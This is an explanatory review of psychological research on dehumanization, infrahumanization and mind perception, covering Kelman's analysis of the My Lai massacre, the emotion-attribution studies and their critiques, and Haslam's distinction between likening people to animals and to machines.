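# Dehumanization, infrahumanization and mind perception: how people come to regard others as lesser

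## What it means to see others as lesser

Dehumanization means seeing or treating people as less than fully human, whether openly or without noticing it. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the ancient Greeks, who regarded foreigners as irrational "barbarians". Aristotle held that some foreigners were "natural slaves", too weak in reason to rule themselves and so better off with a master. Psychologists began studying dehumanization in the second half of the twentieth century, mainly to explain massacres. They have since reported milder forms in hospitals, in workplaces and between people who know each other well.

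Aristotle treated three claims about the natural slave as one: that he was a lower sort of human being, that he had a weaker mind, and that he had less right to decide what happened to him. People, including some researchers, still conflate these judgments. It helps to name them separately as humanity (how fully someone counts as human), mind (how much they can think and feel) and worth (how much it matters what happens to them).

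People can see someone as having less mental capacity without seeing them as lesser. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people readily credit a baby with sensations while knowing that it can barely form an intention or act on one. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the baby matters less than its parents or is less human. Vaes and colleagues make a related point about older children. An adult who rates a child as less rational and less educated than a grown-up is being accurate, and one who uses simpler words for the child's sake is recognizing the child as fully human.

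People can stop caring what happens to someone without doubting that he has a mind or that he is as human as they are. Officers fighting an enemy general, for example, may try to guess his plans and credit him with patience and cunning, yet they would still shell his headquarters without much regret.

### Kelman and the sanctioned massacre

In 1973 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman asked how ordinary people come to take part in what he called sanctioned massacres, the indiscriminate killing of unresisting civilians by soldiers or paramilitaries during an official campaign. He and his colleague Lee Hamilton had started from the massacre at My Lai. On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered that Vietnamese hamlet expecting an enemy battalion, and found old men, women and children. That night the army reported 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons. Later unofficial counts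 ran as high as 500 dead. A court-martial convicted one man, Lieutenant William Calley, of murdering at least twenty-two people. He testified that he had not thought in terms of men, women and children, and that "they were all classified the same."

Kelman and Hamilton (1989), in *The My Lai Massacre*, the opening chapter of *Crimes of Obedience*, attribute such killings to three processes that weaken the ordinary inhibition against killing, rather than to sadism or hatred. Most participants are not sadists, and many organizers of the Holocaust seem to have felt no passionate hatred of Jews. The soldiers at My Lai did rage at their victims, but Kelman and Hamilton regard the rage as more a result of the violence than its source. The first process is authorization, in which an order or a superior's silent approval relieves people of the duty to choose for themselves. The second, routinization,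 breaks the work into small steps and covers it in euphemism, so that moral questions do not arise. The third, dehumanization, changes how the killers see their victims, to whom moral rules no longer seem to apply.

In Kelman's definition of that last process, victims lose "identity", their standing as distinct individuals who can make choices and are entitled to live their own lives. They also lose "community", their membership in a network of people who care for one another. In the terms above, identity combines mind (making choices) with worth (being entitled to a life), and community is mostly a matter of worth. A killer can therefore dehumanize his victim without thinking him stupid or unable to feel. *The policy context of torture* (Kelman, 2005) makes this clearer by applying the same three processes to interrogation. The torturer assumes that the prisoner is guilty, has plans and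 accomplices, and is holding back information. He would have no reason to torture a prisoner if he doubted that the prisoner could feel or know anything. The label "enemy of the state" strips the prisoner of protection by placing him, like the enemy general, outside the moral community.

The evidence that dehumanization explains My Lai is mixed, and it consists of testimony, some of it from men who feared prosecution. Private Paul Meadlo wept as he fired into a group of villagers he had been guarding. Other men refused Calley's orders outright. At the eleven o'clock break, two girls wandered back from their hiding place, and soldiers who had been hunting down survivors an hour earlier invited them to share lunch. Men who no longer saw their victims as human at all would hardly have behaved like this. Authorization explains the episode at least as well, since the soldiers had no reason to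 kill once the job was over. Kelman and Hamilton add that massacre itself produces dehumanization, because participants can justify what they are watching only by coming to believe that the victims deserve it. We cannot tell from a single case how much of the contempt came before the shooting and how much came after.

### The turn to subtle forms

The killers and victims Kelman described belonged to different groups, and most later researchers have also studied dehumanization between groups. An in-group is any group that a person counts as his or her own, and an out-group is any other. These groups can be nations, religions, or two sets of volunteers whom an experimenter has just divided at random. In *Us and Them*, Moshman describes genocide as an extreme outcome of normal identity. In this account, the process begins when people raise one dimension of identity above the rest and divide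 everyone along it, and dehumanization may follow.

Around 2000, psychologists led by Jacques-Philippe Leyens in Belgium extended the idea beyond war. In *The emotional side of prejudice*, Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000) reasoned that if people favor their own group and believe that groups have different essences, they must think their own group's essence is better. They looked for signs of this in the emotions people attribute to others. They used the term infrahumanization for the tendency to attribute more of the emotions thought to be unique to humans to one's own group than to another. This tendency doesn't require hatred. According to *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation*, a summary of the research program, it appears in both high-status and low-status groups, even when the groups are not in conflict.

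In the 2006 review *Dehumanization*, Haslam widened the field again by arguing that dehumanization is also part of everyday social life. Nearly every earlier theory had tied it to aggression and extreme dislike. Haslam divided dehumanization into two forms, likening people to animals and likening them to machines. Researchers in this line of work treat humanity as a matter of degree, so someone can dehumanize a person while granting them most human qualities.

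*Darker Demons of Our Nature* argues for returning to the study of open, conscious denials of humanity, because these are still surprisingly common and predict aggressive attitudes better than subtle measures or dislike do on their own. In a later survey of the field, Haslam himself worries about how many definitions and methods now share the word "dehumanization". *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* observes that theorists place blatant and subtle dehumanization on a single continuum, but the evidence linking blatant dehumanization to atrocity comes mostly from history, especially propaganda, while the evidence for subtle dehumanization comes mostly from the laboratory. A reluctance to credit foreigners with nostalgia may be a weak form of whatever was at work in Rwanda, or it may be something else, and using the same name for both is not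 evidence either way.

A finding about young children suggests that judging someone less human differs from merely liking them less. Vaes and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers put three- to six-year-olds into arbitrary groups. The children liked the other group less whatever their stage of development, but only those who had begun to understand that another person can hold a false belief also rated the other group as less human.

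### Minds, moral agents and moral patients

Mind perception is how people judge whether something has a mind and what that mind can do and feel. Research on it began separately and did not at first concern out-groups. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had about two thousand people compare thirteen characters online, including a baby, a dog, a robot, a man in a vegetative state and God. Most of the variation in the answers fell along two dimensions, agency (the perceived capacity to plan, think and control oneself) and experience (the perceived capacity to feel).

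The two dimensions were linked to different moral judgments. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation between experience and deserved punishment was only 0.22. Reluctance to harm a character showed the reverse pattern, with correlations of 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency. Gray and colleagues connect this to an old distinction in philosophy between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom right or wrong can be done. Most adults are both. A baby is a moral patient but scarcely a moral agent, so harming it can be a serious wrong even though nobody blames it for what it does.

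These correlations cover only thirteen characters, several of them very unusual, so a few extreme cases could change the figures a good deal. They still give a reason to doubt the simple rule that less mind means less worth, because the worth an observer assigns depends on which part of the mind seems to be missing.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers using an explicit measure ask people for their judgment. Volunteers might rate how rational a group is, or mark how evolved they think it is on a drawing that runs from ape to upright human. Researchers using an implicit measure infer the judgment from behavior that people don't fully control, usually their speed. In a typical task, volunteers use two keys to sort names and emotion words. If they sort faster when words like "remorse" share a key with names from their own group than with names from the other group, researchers conclude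 that the first pairing is more familiar to them. Haslam reports that infrahumanization appears on both kinds of measure.

The distinction between explicit and implicit measures is separate from the distinction between blatant and subtle dehumanization. A questionnaire about which nations feel nostalgia, for example, is an explicit measure of subtle dehumanization, because people answer it directly but may not realize that their answers bear on anyone's humanity.

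Some newer methods don't rely on words. In four experiments that Vaes and colleagues review, scalp electrodes recorded volunteers' brain activity as they watched a series of human faces with an occasional doll-like face. About 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, brain activity differed between human and doll-like faces, regardless of the faces' group. A later signal, which grows when something stands out from the rest, did depend on group in three of the four experiments, where the doll stood out less among out-group faces than among in-group ones. Vaes and colleagues conclude that people first detect a mind and then decide how much of a mind to attribute, and that dehumanization happens at the later step. This would resolve an old puzzle about how people can deny the humanity of someone they must first have recognized as human. A voltage is only indirect evidence of a judgment about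 minds, but the signal did correlate with a separate behavioral test of mind attribution.

Many experiments on dehumanization depend on a statistical idea called an interaction effect. Suppose volunteers rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly people in their own nation and a neighboring one feel secondary emotions, which people think are uniquely human (remorse, nostalgia), and primary emotions, which they think animals share (fear, anger).

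| | Own nation | Neighboring nation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary emotions | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Primary emotions | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, (6 − 4) − (5 − 5) = 2. A nonzero interaction means that the effect of one factor (whose nation it is) depends on another (which kind of emotion). If the volunteers had given primary emotions a 7 for their own nation and a 5 for the neighbors, both gaps would be 2 and the interaction would be zero. They would then be rating the neighbors lower on everything, as people do with groups they know or like less. Infrahumanization researchers look for the pattern in the table because it suggests that people are withholding secondary emotions in particular.

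An interaction can still mislead. It would also equal 2 if volunteers gave both nations a 5 for secondary emotions, but gave their own nation a 4 and the neighbors a 6 for primary emotions. They would then be seeing more fear and anger in the neighbors without denying them any emotion, so the individual ratings matter as well as the difference between the gaps. The interaction also doesn't explain the pattern of ratings, which ordinary favoritism could produce if people find remorse and nostalgia more flattering than fear and anger.

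### A mind above the human range

All of this research concerns how people judge other people, or beings whose minds they take to be simpler or stranger than their own. None of these psychologists set out to determine which of these mechanisms would operate in a mind that had human social instincts but was far faster and more capable than any human.

When people in one nation credit people in another with less capacity for remorse, they are almost certainly wrong, and researchers can treat the gap as a bias. But a mind that planned much better than humans would be right to rate human planning below its own, much as an adult is right about a four-year-old. We could not infer contempt from that rating alone. People rate a baby's abilities low without thinking the baby feels less or matters less. We would need to know whether the mind did the same with humans, or whether its low rating of their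 abilities also lowered its view of their feelings and worth.

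## Denying other groups the emotions thought unique to humans

Leyens and colleagues based infrahumanization theory on the idea that ordinary people believe humans have an essence other animals lack, made up of intelligence, language and the finer feelings. In *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023) note that French speakers call these feelings *sentiments*, which take some thought, and distinguish them from *émotions*, which are hot passions. Leyens and colleagues proposed that people see their own group as having more of the human essence than other groups. They chose the prefix "infra" because they did not mean that people deny the other group's humanity altogether. The theory therefore avoids one common objection to dehumanization as an explanation of atrocities, namely that killers often humiliate their victims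 in ways that would be pointless with animals.

The theory predicts that people will attribute more secondary emotions to their own group than to other groups, including unpleasant ones (guilt, remorse) as well as pleasant ones (hope, admiration). They should attribute primary emotions about equally, although Leyens and colleagues allowed that ordinary favoritism might lead people to attribute somewhat more joy to their own group.

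Unpleasant secondary emotions, such as remorse, help test whether people see their own group as more human or merely like it more. Someone who merely likes his own group should attribute plenty of hope to it and little remorse. If he also attributes more remorse to it than to other groups, liking doesn't seem to explain his answers, and a belief about who is fully human might. Leyens and colleagues wrote in 2001 that if the effect were only a preference for pleasant things, it "would lose its interest and originality".

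They reported three studies that year with students from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain, two groups who tended to dislike each other. The students read a list of emotions and picked those that best described a group. In the first study, the list included secondary emotions such as nostalgia, compassion, pride and remorse, and primary emotions such as fear and surprise. The students chose more secondary emotions for their own group, both pleasant and unpleasant, and about the same number of primary emotions for both groups. Other researchers later reported the same pattern between nations, religions and ethnic groups, and even between groups an experimenter had just made up.

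### The standard task

Most later researchers replaced the list with ratings. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, ran a typical version of the task before going on to criticize it. First they had sixty people rate 54 emotion words for how far humans experience them more than other species do, and for how pleasant they are to feel. From these ratings they chose sixteen words, four of each kind:

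- **Uniquely human and pleasant:** nostalgia, optimism, humility, hope
- **Uniquely human and unpleasant:** disillusion, regret, melancholy, remorse
- **Shared with animals and pleasant:** happiness, tenderness, surprise, love
- **Shared with animals and unpleasant:** fear, loneliness, sadness, nervousness

New volunteers then answered questions such as how strongly a typical criminal feels nostalgia, moving a slider from "not at all" (scored 0) to "very strongly" (100). They rated both groups on all sixteen words, and half of them rated their own group first. The researchers averaged each set of four words and looked for the interaction described in the previous section, a wider gap between the groups on secondary emotions than on primary ones. Finally, they checked whether the gap held for the unpleasant words too.

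Enock and colleagues did this in six experiments with 130 people each. Christians rated Muslims, for example, and people who accept climate change rated people who deny it. The results only partly matched the theory. Volunteers thought four of the six out-groups felt less uniquely human emotion, both pleasant and unpleasant, than their own group, but also less of some emotions that animals share. They thought the other two out-groups, convicted criminals and opponents of vaccination, felt more unpleasant emotion than their own group.

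The answers about criminals point to a weakness that Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also see in the method. People may attribute an emotion to a group because of its situation, whatever they think of its essence. They may expect criminals to feel regret, for example, because being in prison gives them reason to. Besides thinking secondary emotions more human than primary ones, people think they last longer, show less on the face, appear later in childhood and have more to do with morality. A volunteer who denies these emotions to foreigners may therefore be judging the foreigners immature or immoral, or may not know them well enough to notice what they feel. Cortes and colleagues found some evidence in 2005 that unfamiliarity cannot explain the whole effect.

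### Replies to strangers and help after a hurricane

Two lines of research linked these judgments to how people treat others. In 2002 Vaes, Paladino and Leyens used what they called a lost e-mail, a message from a stranger who expressed either a secondary emotion, such as disappointment, or a primary one, such as anger. People responded more helpfully to the secondary emotion. In 2003 Vaes and colleagues ran four more studies that also varied the other person's group. The first contrasted just two words, "indignation" and "rage". According to Giner-Sorolla and colleagues, people who expressed a secondary emotion were treated more warmly only if they belonged to the participant's own group. The theory's explanation is that an outsider who expresses indignation is claiming a humanity that the reader doesn't grant him.

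The other study took place two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck the southern United States in 2005. In *Aid in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Cuddy, Rock and Norton (2007) asked White and non-White participants what a particular victim, either Black or White, was feeling, and whether they intended to help such victims. Participants thought a victim from another racial group felt less anguish, mourning and remorse than a victim from their own. The more of these emotions participants attributed to an out-group victim, the more willing they were to help, whereas attributions of anger and rage did not predict helping. In a later paper on disaster aid, Andrighetto and colleagues note that the link held for both White and non-White Americans.

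The Katrina result is a correlation between two answers on a questionnaire, so it can't establish which came first. People who had already decided to help may have found it easier to imagine the victim grieving. Participants also reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

### Remorse feels bad but marks a kind person

The argument from unpleasant emotions assumes that people who favor their own group will want to avoid attributing guilt and remorse to it. But these emotions are unpleasant mainly for the person who feels them, and they are a good sign to everyone else, because someone who feels remorse after doing wrong is likely to apologize and make amends. Enock and colleagues therefore distinguish an emotion's valence (how pleasant it is to feel) from whether it is prosocial or antisocial (roughly, whether it suggests a kind or an unkind person). Schadenfreude,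 pleasure at someone else's misfortune, is the opposite of remorse in both respects, since it feels good but reflects badly on the person who feels it.

If this is right, crediting one's own group with more remorse is a compliment, and the test doesn't rule out favoritism as it was meant to. In most infrahumanization experiments, the secondary emotions were both more human and kinder than the primary ones. Researchers call the difference in kindness a confound because it comes along with the difference they meant to study.

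Terskova and Agadullina (2022), in *The Role of Valence and Uniqueness of Emotions*, cite an earlier Israeli study in which Jewish participants attributed more pleasant emotions to Jews and more unpleasant ones to Arabs, as favoritism would predict. They add that many researchers never reported whether valence mattered, or used words of only one valence.

To separate the two explanations, Enock and colleagues needed emotions that are uniquely human and plainly unkind. They repeated their six comparisons with new volunteers, keeping nostalgia, optimism, humility and hope but replacing the unpleasant human emotions with arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn. They changed the shared emotions in the same way, using happiness, tenderness, love and friendliness as the pleasant ones and hostility, irritation, anger and disgust as the unpleasant ones. Leyens and colleagues had written in 2000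 that "no qualification is made for positive or negative secondary emotions", so under their theory people should attribute even scorn more to their own group than to others.

In all six experiments, the volunteers instead credited the out-group with less of the kind human emotions and more of the unkind ones. People despise most of these groups for particular reasons, which might have driven the result, so Enock and colleagues ran a final experiment with groups nobody had heard of. They asked 130 people to guess the number of dots in a series of pictures and arbitrarily told each person that they were an "object-estimator" or a "spatial-estimator". These people also thought that the other type of estimator felt more arrogance and less hope.

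Infrahumanization could still have been present alongside the favoritism. If so, averaged across the kind and unkind words, volunteers should have denied the out-group uniquely human emotions more than shared ones. In four of the seven comparisons, the overall gap between the groups did not depend on whether an emotion was uniquely human. In two, the ones about climate change deniers and people who broke social distancing rules, volunteers credited the out-group with more uniquely human emotion than they did their own group. In the remaining comparison, the gap did depend on the type of emotion, but volunteers credited child molesters with less of both types, so Enock and colleagues did not count it as infrahumanization.

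### Whether the confound explains helping

Enock and Over (2022) asked in *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions* whether the studies of helping had the same flaw. Grief and remorse make a victim more sympathetic than rage does, and a stranger who writes that he is disappointed seems nicer than one who writes that he is angry.

They began by reproducing the old result. Two hundred right-wing British Christians rated the emotions of either Christians or Muslims and said how likely they were to donate to a food bank serving that group. For each extra point (out of 100) of remorse, grief and guilt that they attributed to the group, their willingness to help rose by about 0.6 points. The rage, anger and panic they attributed to the group was unrelated to their willingness to help. The theory predicts both results.

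Enock and Over then gave another two hundred people words balanced for kindness. Willingness to help rose with admiration, humility and optimism, but fell by about 0.55 points for each point of contempt, envy and resentment, which are also thought unique to humans. For Muslim recipients, it fell by 0.8 points. The emotions shared with animals showed the same pattern, as willingness to help rose with contentment, joy and tenderness and fell with anger, frustration and irritation.

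Two experiments directly varied the emotions expressed in imaginary e-mails asking for a favor. In one e-mail, the sender had been passed over for promotion and wanted a nomination for the next round. He expressed admiration, humility and optimism in one version and contempt, resentment and envy in another. Across 130 readers, willingness to help averaged 61 out of 100 when the sender expressed kind emotions and 34 when he expressed unkind ones. Whether the emotions were uniquely human made no reliable difference (46 versus 49).

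One part of the 2003 result is harder to explain this way. If indignation just sounds nicer than rage, it should help outsiders too, but in the studies by Vaes and colleagues it did not. Enock and Over tested for that pattern in their last experiment. They had 130 right-wing Christians who had voted for Brexit read e-mails from Christians asking for help for a church or from Muslims asking for help for a mosque. Readers were more willing to help the Christians, and they preferred kind emotions to about the same degree whoever had sent the e-mail. The humanness of the emotions made no difference for either group of senders. The experiment therefore did not find the earlier effect, but these readers were saying what they would do about a made-up request, and replies to what looks like a real message may be a better measure.

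### How far the problem spreads

In 2023 Vaes argued that many more studies had separated dehumanization from dislike than the critics admitted. Bunce and colleagues, including Over, tried to settle the matter in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (2025). They searched the literature since 2000 and found 84 papers, containing 152 studies, that compared primary with secondary emotions in the usual way. They added other emotion words to those the studies had used, making 250 in all, and had 600 people rate them. Two hundred people rated how uniquely human each emotion was, another 200 how pleasant it was, and the rest how kind a person who regularly felt it was likely to be. Remorse scored 61 out of 100 for kindness but only 38 for pleasantness.

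They used these ratings to check each study's word list. In 121 of the 152 studies, or 79.6%, the secondary emotions were kinder than the primary ones. Among the ten most cited papers, this was true of 21 of 22 studies, or 95.5%. The primary emotions were kinder in 25 studies, and only six studies had no confound. McWaters and Hawkins ran one of those six but could not analyze the effect because their measure was unreliable.

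Bunce and colleagues counted a study as confounded even if the difference appeared only among its pleasant words or only among its unpleasant ones. With 200 raters, even a fairly small difference is statistically significant. But averaged over all the studies, secondary emotions were rated 0.65 standard deviations kinder than primary ones, which is not a small difference.

Researchers had mostly picked the nicer uniquely human emotions, though they did not have to. Across the 250 words, uniquely human emotions were very slightly less kind than shared ones (a correlation of −0.13), and the ten that people rated most human included wickedness as well as modesty and nostalgia.

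A study's conclusion may still be right even if its word list was confounded, so Bunce and colleagues ran an experiment to see how much the words matter. They had 140 right-wing British Christians rate the emotions of Christians and Muslims, using both the most confounded list they had found and the best-matched one. On the confounded list, secondary emotions such as adoration, compassion and concern scored 68 for kindness, while primary emotions such as anger, anguish and attraction scored 49. On the matched list, both kinds scored 59.

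| Word list | Type of emotion | Christians | Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | Secondary | 70.20 | 60.61 | 9.59 |
| Confounded | Primary | 63.92 | 63.21 | 0.71 |
| Matched | Secondary | 66.69 | 62.07 | 4.62 |
| Matched | Primary | 65.68 | 61.43 | 4.25 |

With the confounded list, the interaction is 9.59 − 0.71 = 8.88 points, and those two rows alone would look like a clear case of infrahumanizing Muslims. With the matched list, the interaction for the same people on the same day is 4.62 − 4.25 = 0.37 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

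Overall favoritism barely changed when the words were matched. Averaged over both kinds of emotion, the gap between Christians and Muslims was 5.2 points with the confounded words and 4.4 with the matched ones. Participants thought their own group felt more of nearly every emotion, and with the confounded words this preference was concentrated in the secondary emotions.

This experiment covers one pair of groups and the two most extreme lists out of 152, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would disappear in an ordinary study. It also doesn't fully isolate kindness. Only three of the ten secondary words on the confounded list (embarrassment, resentment and concern) are clearly unpleasant, against five of the ten primary ones, so pleasantness may explain part of the effect. Kindness and pleasantness are closely related, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 250 words, and a reviewer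 argued that researchers who had balanced their lists for pleasantness had therefore already dealt with the problem. But the two differ for words like remorse, which is unpleasant to feel but suggests kindness, and infrahumanization researchers relied on such words to make their case.

### The defense, and what is left

The fullest reply is *Dehumanization after all* by Vaes, who had worked with Leyens on the original papers. It answers a companion critique, *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics* (Enock, Flavell and colleagues, 2021), which concerned character traits instead of emotions. Vaes objected to relying on a few words that strangers had sorted in advance, because people disagree about which qualities are human. He had about 250 British people rate sixty traits for how human and how desirable each was, and for how typical it was of UK nationals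 and of immigrants. For each person, he then calculated whether the traits they thought typical of a group were also the ones they thought human, after removing the influence of desirability.

The correlations were tiny but reliably higher for UK nationals than for immigrants, meaning that participants thought the traits typical of immigrants were less human. Favoritism can't easily explain this, because the participants, most of them left-wing, rated immigrants more favorably than their own nation. The difference was largest for faults, perhaps because people find it comforting to regard their own failings as only human.

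This is the best evidence that judging a group less human can differ from thinking less of it. It doesn't vindicate the studies of emotions, because Vaes did not measure emotions, but it does suggest redoing them by treating humanness as a matter of degree and letting each participant judge it. Bunce and colleagues acknowledge that their criticism does not apply to a handful of earlier studies that treated humanness this way, including one by Castano and Giner-Sorolla on how people see a group that their own side has killed. They also say they have not refuted the theory, and that infrahumanization may still be found reliably between some groups. Ma and colleagues conclude that infrahumanization operates alongside ordinary preference, especially when relations between groups are at their worst.

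*No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (Hui and Kung, 2026) tested for infrahumanization with better-matched emotion words and did not find it. In the study, 235 Hong Kong children aged nine to twelve rated four imaginary classmates, two of whom preferred toys and playmates typical of the other sex. Hui and Kung used ratings published by Bunce and colleagues to match secondary emotions (pride, hope, regret and guilt) with primary ones (happiness, surprise, fear and sadness) for both kindness and pleasantness. The children attributed secondary emotions almost equally to conforming and nonconforming classmates (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Yet in an earlier study by Hui and Kung, children of the same age had rated nonconforming classmates as more like animals than conforming ones.

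This result is stronger evidence against infrahumanization than for favoritism. Children who simply preferred the conforming classmates should have attributed more of both kinds of emotion to them, but these children didn't. They rated primary emotions higher for whichever child played with dolls, boy or girl, which looks more like a stereotype about girls than favoritism. The kindness ratings also came from English-speaking adults, while the children read Chinese.

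The observation Leyens and colleagues made in 2001 has held up in the sense that people do tend to think other groups feel less compassion and remorse than their own. They are also less willing to help those they see that way. However, researchers have not shown that this comes from a separate judgment about who is fully human. The emotion studies were supposed to measure how human people considered other groups, but they mostly measured how much people liked them. If liking is what matters, a mind with human social instincts might attribute more or less feeling to humans depending on whether it regarded them as its own side, regardless of how refined it considered those feelings.

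## Likening people to animals and to machines

Infrahumanization researchers treat being human as having traits that other animals lack. In his 2006 review, Haslam argued that people also use the word "human" in another sense. Most people would list wings among the central features of a bird, although bats and beetles have wings too. Similarly, people may regard curiosity as central to being human without believing that only humans are curious.

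Haslam uses the term human uniqueness for the traits people think only humans have, such as civility, refinement, self-control, moral sense and reasoning. People think children acquire these late, through upbringing, and expect them to vary between cultures. He uses the term human nature for the traits people think typical of humans, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and individual will. People think these appear early in life, exist in every culture and lie deep in a person's character. A trait can be human in both senses, in one or in neither. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, an article in which the researchers explain their work to general readers, gives an example of each combination:

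| | Part of human nature | Not part of human nature |
|---|---|---|
| **Unique to humans** | Imagination | Politeness |
| **Not unique to humans** | Curiosity | Timidity |

Each sense of "human" has its own form of dehumanization. Animalistic dehumanization means denying people the traits that set humans apart from animals, so that they seem coarse, childish and ruled by appetite. Mechanistic dehumanization means denying people the traits of human nature, which set humans apart from machines, so that they seem cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable.

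Haslam proposed that the two forms involve different feelings. Likening people to animals ranks them below oneself and goes with disgust or contempt. Likening them to machines puts them at a distance, without necessarily ranking them lower, and goes with indifference. He based this on other scholars' accounts of racism, medicine and technology. He also thought the two forms could occur together, as in violent pornography that both degrades women and treats them as objects.

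### Rating oneself as more human than others

Haslam, Bain and colleagues (2005) had already tested the distinction in *More human than you*. Volunteers rated eighty personality traits on whether they are unique to humans and whether they are part of human nature. In three studies, the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related. For example, "analytical" and "absentminded" scored high on uniqueness, while "passionate" and "sociable" scored high on human nature.

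When undergraduates rated themselves and the average student, they rated themselves higher on human nature traits but not on uniquely human ones. They saw other people as slightly more like machines than themselves, but no more like animals. The effect remained when the researchers took account of how desirable each trait was, so vanity doesn't explain it. According to In-Mind, people even think they have more of the undesirable human nature traits than others do.

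One possible reason is that people feel their own worry and enthusiasm directly but have to infer everyone else's. Another is that calling a fault "only human" helps excuse it. If the first explanation is right, people can see others as a little machine-like without disliking them or thinking of them as members of another group. However, the students were comparing themselves with an "average student", an abstraction that may seem to have less of an inner life than a friend would.

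### Artists and businesspeople

Loughnan and Haslam (2007), in *Animals and androids*, looked for the same two patterns in an implicit task. They chose artists, who have a reputation for feeling and imagination but little restraint, and businesspeople, who have the opposite reputation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Animals and Androids*, they flashed words on a screen for less than a second each, and undergraduates decided whether each word belonged to either of two categories, such as "artist" and "animal". As in other implicit tasks, the researchers took an easy pairing of two categories as a sign that people associated them.

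The students associated artists with human nature traits and animal words such as "kangaroo", and businesspeople with uniquely human traits and words such as "android" and "computer". Some of the traits were unflattering, including "rude" and "hard-hearted" (Association for Psychological Science, *How Do I Hate Thee?*).

The link between businesspeople and computers is weak evidence of dehumanization, because businesspeople spend much of the day using computers. A student could associate "boardroom" with "software" without thinking that anyone there lacks feelings. The links with personality traits are harder to dismiss this way, but they may only show that the students knew the usual stereotypes. Loughnan and Haslam wrote that they could not conclude from their results that people directly liken these groups to nonhumans.

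### Typical targets

Animalistic dehumanization usually targets ethnic and racial groups. Haslam cites comparisons of Africans to apes and of immigrants and genocide victims to vermin. He also cites older descriptions of people with cognitive disabilities as impulsive, prone to crime and insensitive to pain. Such associations persist in milder forms. In *Afterimages of savages*, Saminaden, Loughnan and Haslam (2010) found that participants associated traditional peoples with animals and children more readily than they did people from industrialized societies, and attributed fewer uniquely human traits to traditional peoples.

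Mechanistic dehumanization is a common theme in criticism of medicine and modern work. Haslam describes complaints that hospitals standardize care, trust instruments over patients' own accounts of how they feel, and treat people as passive bodies to work on. Some doctors may distance themselves from patients in this way to cope with the distress of treating the dying. According to In-Mind, people stereotype businesspeople and police officers as robot-like, and in a conflict such groups might come to seem "mere cogs in a soulless machine".

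Much of the writing on dehumanization in medicine concerns how institutions treat people, which isn't direct evidence of what anyone working there believes. A hospital could process its patients like parts on an assembly line even if every nurse saw them as warm and distinct individuals.

People can also dehumanize ethnic groups mechanistically. In *Attributing human uniqueness and human nature to cultural groups*, Bain, Park and colleagues (2009) asked Anglo-Australians and ethnic Chinese people about both groups. In total, 200 participants judged values and traits, and 151 judged emotions. By Enock and colleagues' summary, both groups credited Chinese people with less human nature and Anglo-Australians with less human uniqueness, so each group denied one kind of humanity to itself. Enock and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have shared stereotypes, which seems a better explanation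 than either group's wish to feel more human.

The distinction may still matter for how people treat others. Andrighetto and colleagues found in 2014 that Italians tended to see Haitians as more animal-like and Japanese people as more machine-like. Italians who held either perception more strongly were less willing to help that country's earthquake victims.

### How people picture minds above their own

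In 2008 Haslam and four colleagues compared humans with beings above them as well as below. They asked people in Australia, China and Italy which mental capacities distinguish humans from animals, robots and supernatural beings. The answers followed a similar pattern in all three countries:

| Compared with humans | Lacks | Has more of |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Higher reasoning, refined emotion | Perception |
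| Robots | Mainly emotion and desire | |
| Supernatural beings | | Reasoning, perception |

As In-Mind notes, human uniqueness separated people from animals in all three countries, and human nature separated them from robots.

These participants were judging capacities on a list. In *Folk conceptions of humanness*, Bain, Vaes and colleagues let 315 people from the same three countries describe humanness in their own words. The answers differed more between countries, both in which characteristics people mentioned and in how much weight they gave to each of Haslam's two senses.

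The belief that humans think differently from animals seems to be very widespread. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness* reports interviews with 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults (figures from Discover's *Do Animals Think and Feel Like Us?*). Most said that animals can think and feel, but people in every society denied that animals have humanlike thoughts. Opinions about humanlike feelings varied more.

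In the three-country results, people rank their own reasoning above that of animals and below that of supernatural beings, which suggests that they don't think of human reasoning as the highest possible kind. A more capable mind that judged humans by this standard would find them lacking in reason, much as people find animals. It would have no particular grounds for thinking them cold or empty, so any dehumanization would more likely liken them to animals than to machines. This is only an inference from how people imagine higher beings, and an actual mind of that kind might care about other differences.

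People can imagine a being as morally above them without thinking it much more rational. Before running their experiments on groups, Enock and colleagues asked thirty people to compare humans with animals, robots and angels on sixty traits, using a scale from −50 (only the other being has the trait) to +50 (only humans have it). Participants thought selfishness (43.6) and corruption (42.3) most distinguished humans from angels, and that honesty (−16.8) and kindness (−13.4) belonged more to angels. They saw little difference between the two in rationality (7.6) or wisdom (−4.4). The sample was small, and angels are good by definition, so people might well answer differently about another kind of superior being.

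People can credit a group with more-than-human powers and still set it apart from ordinary humans, so such credit is not necessarily respectful. In *A Superhumanization Bias in Whites' Perceptions of Blacks*, Waytz reports five studies in which white Americans attributed supernatural or magical qualities to Black people more than to white people.

### Corruption and arrogance are human traits too

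Civility, reason and warmth are good qualities, so favoritism might explain these results, as it might those of the emotion studies. Enock and colleagues argued that the original list of eighty traits left out unpleasant ones that people also consider human, such as jealousy, selfishness and corruption.

Thirty raters agreed that traits such as "corrupt" and "generous" are human. In the comparison with animals, "corrupt" scored 39.0 and "cultured" 38.3. "Jealous" and "generous" were among the five traits that most distinguished humans from robots.

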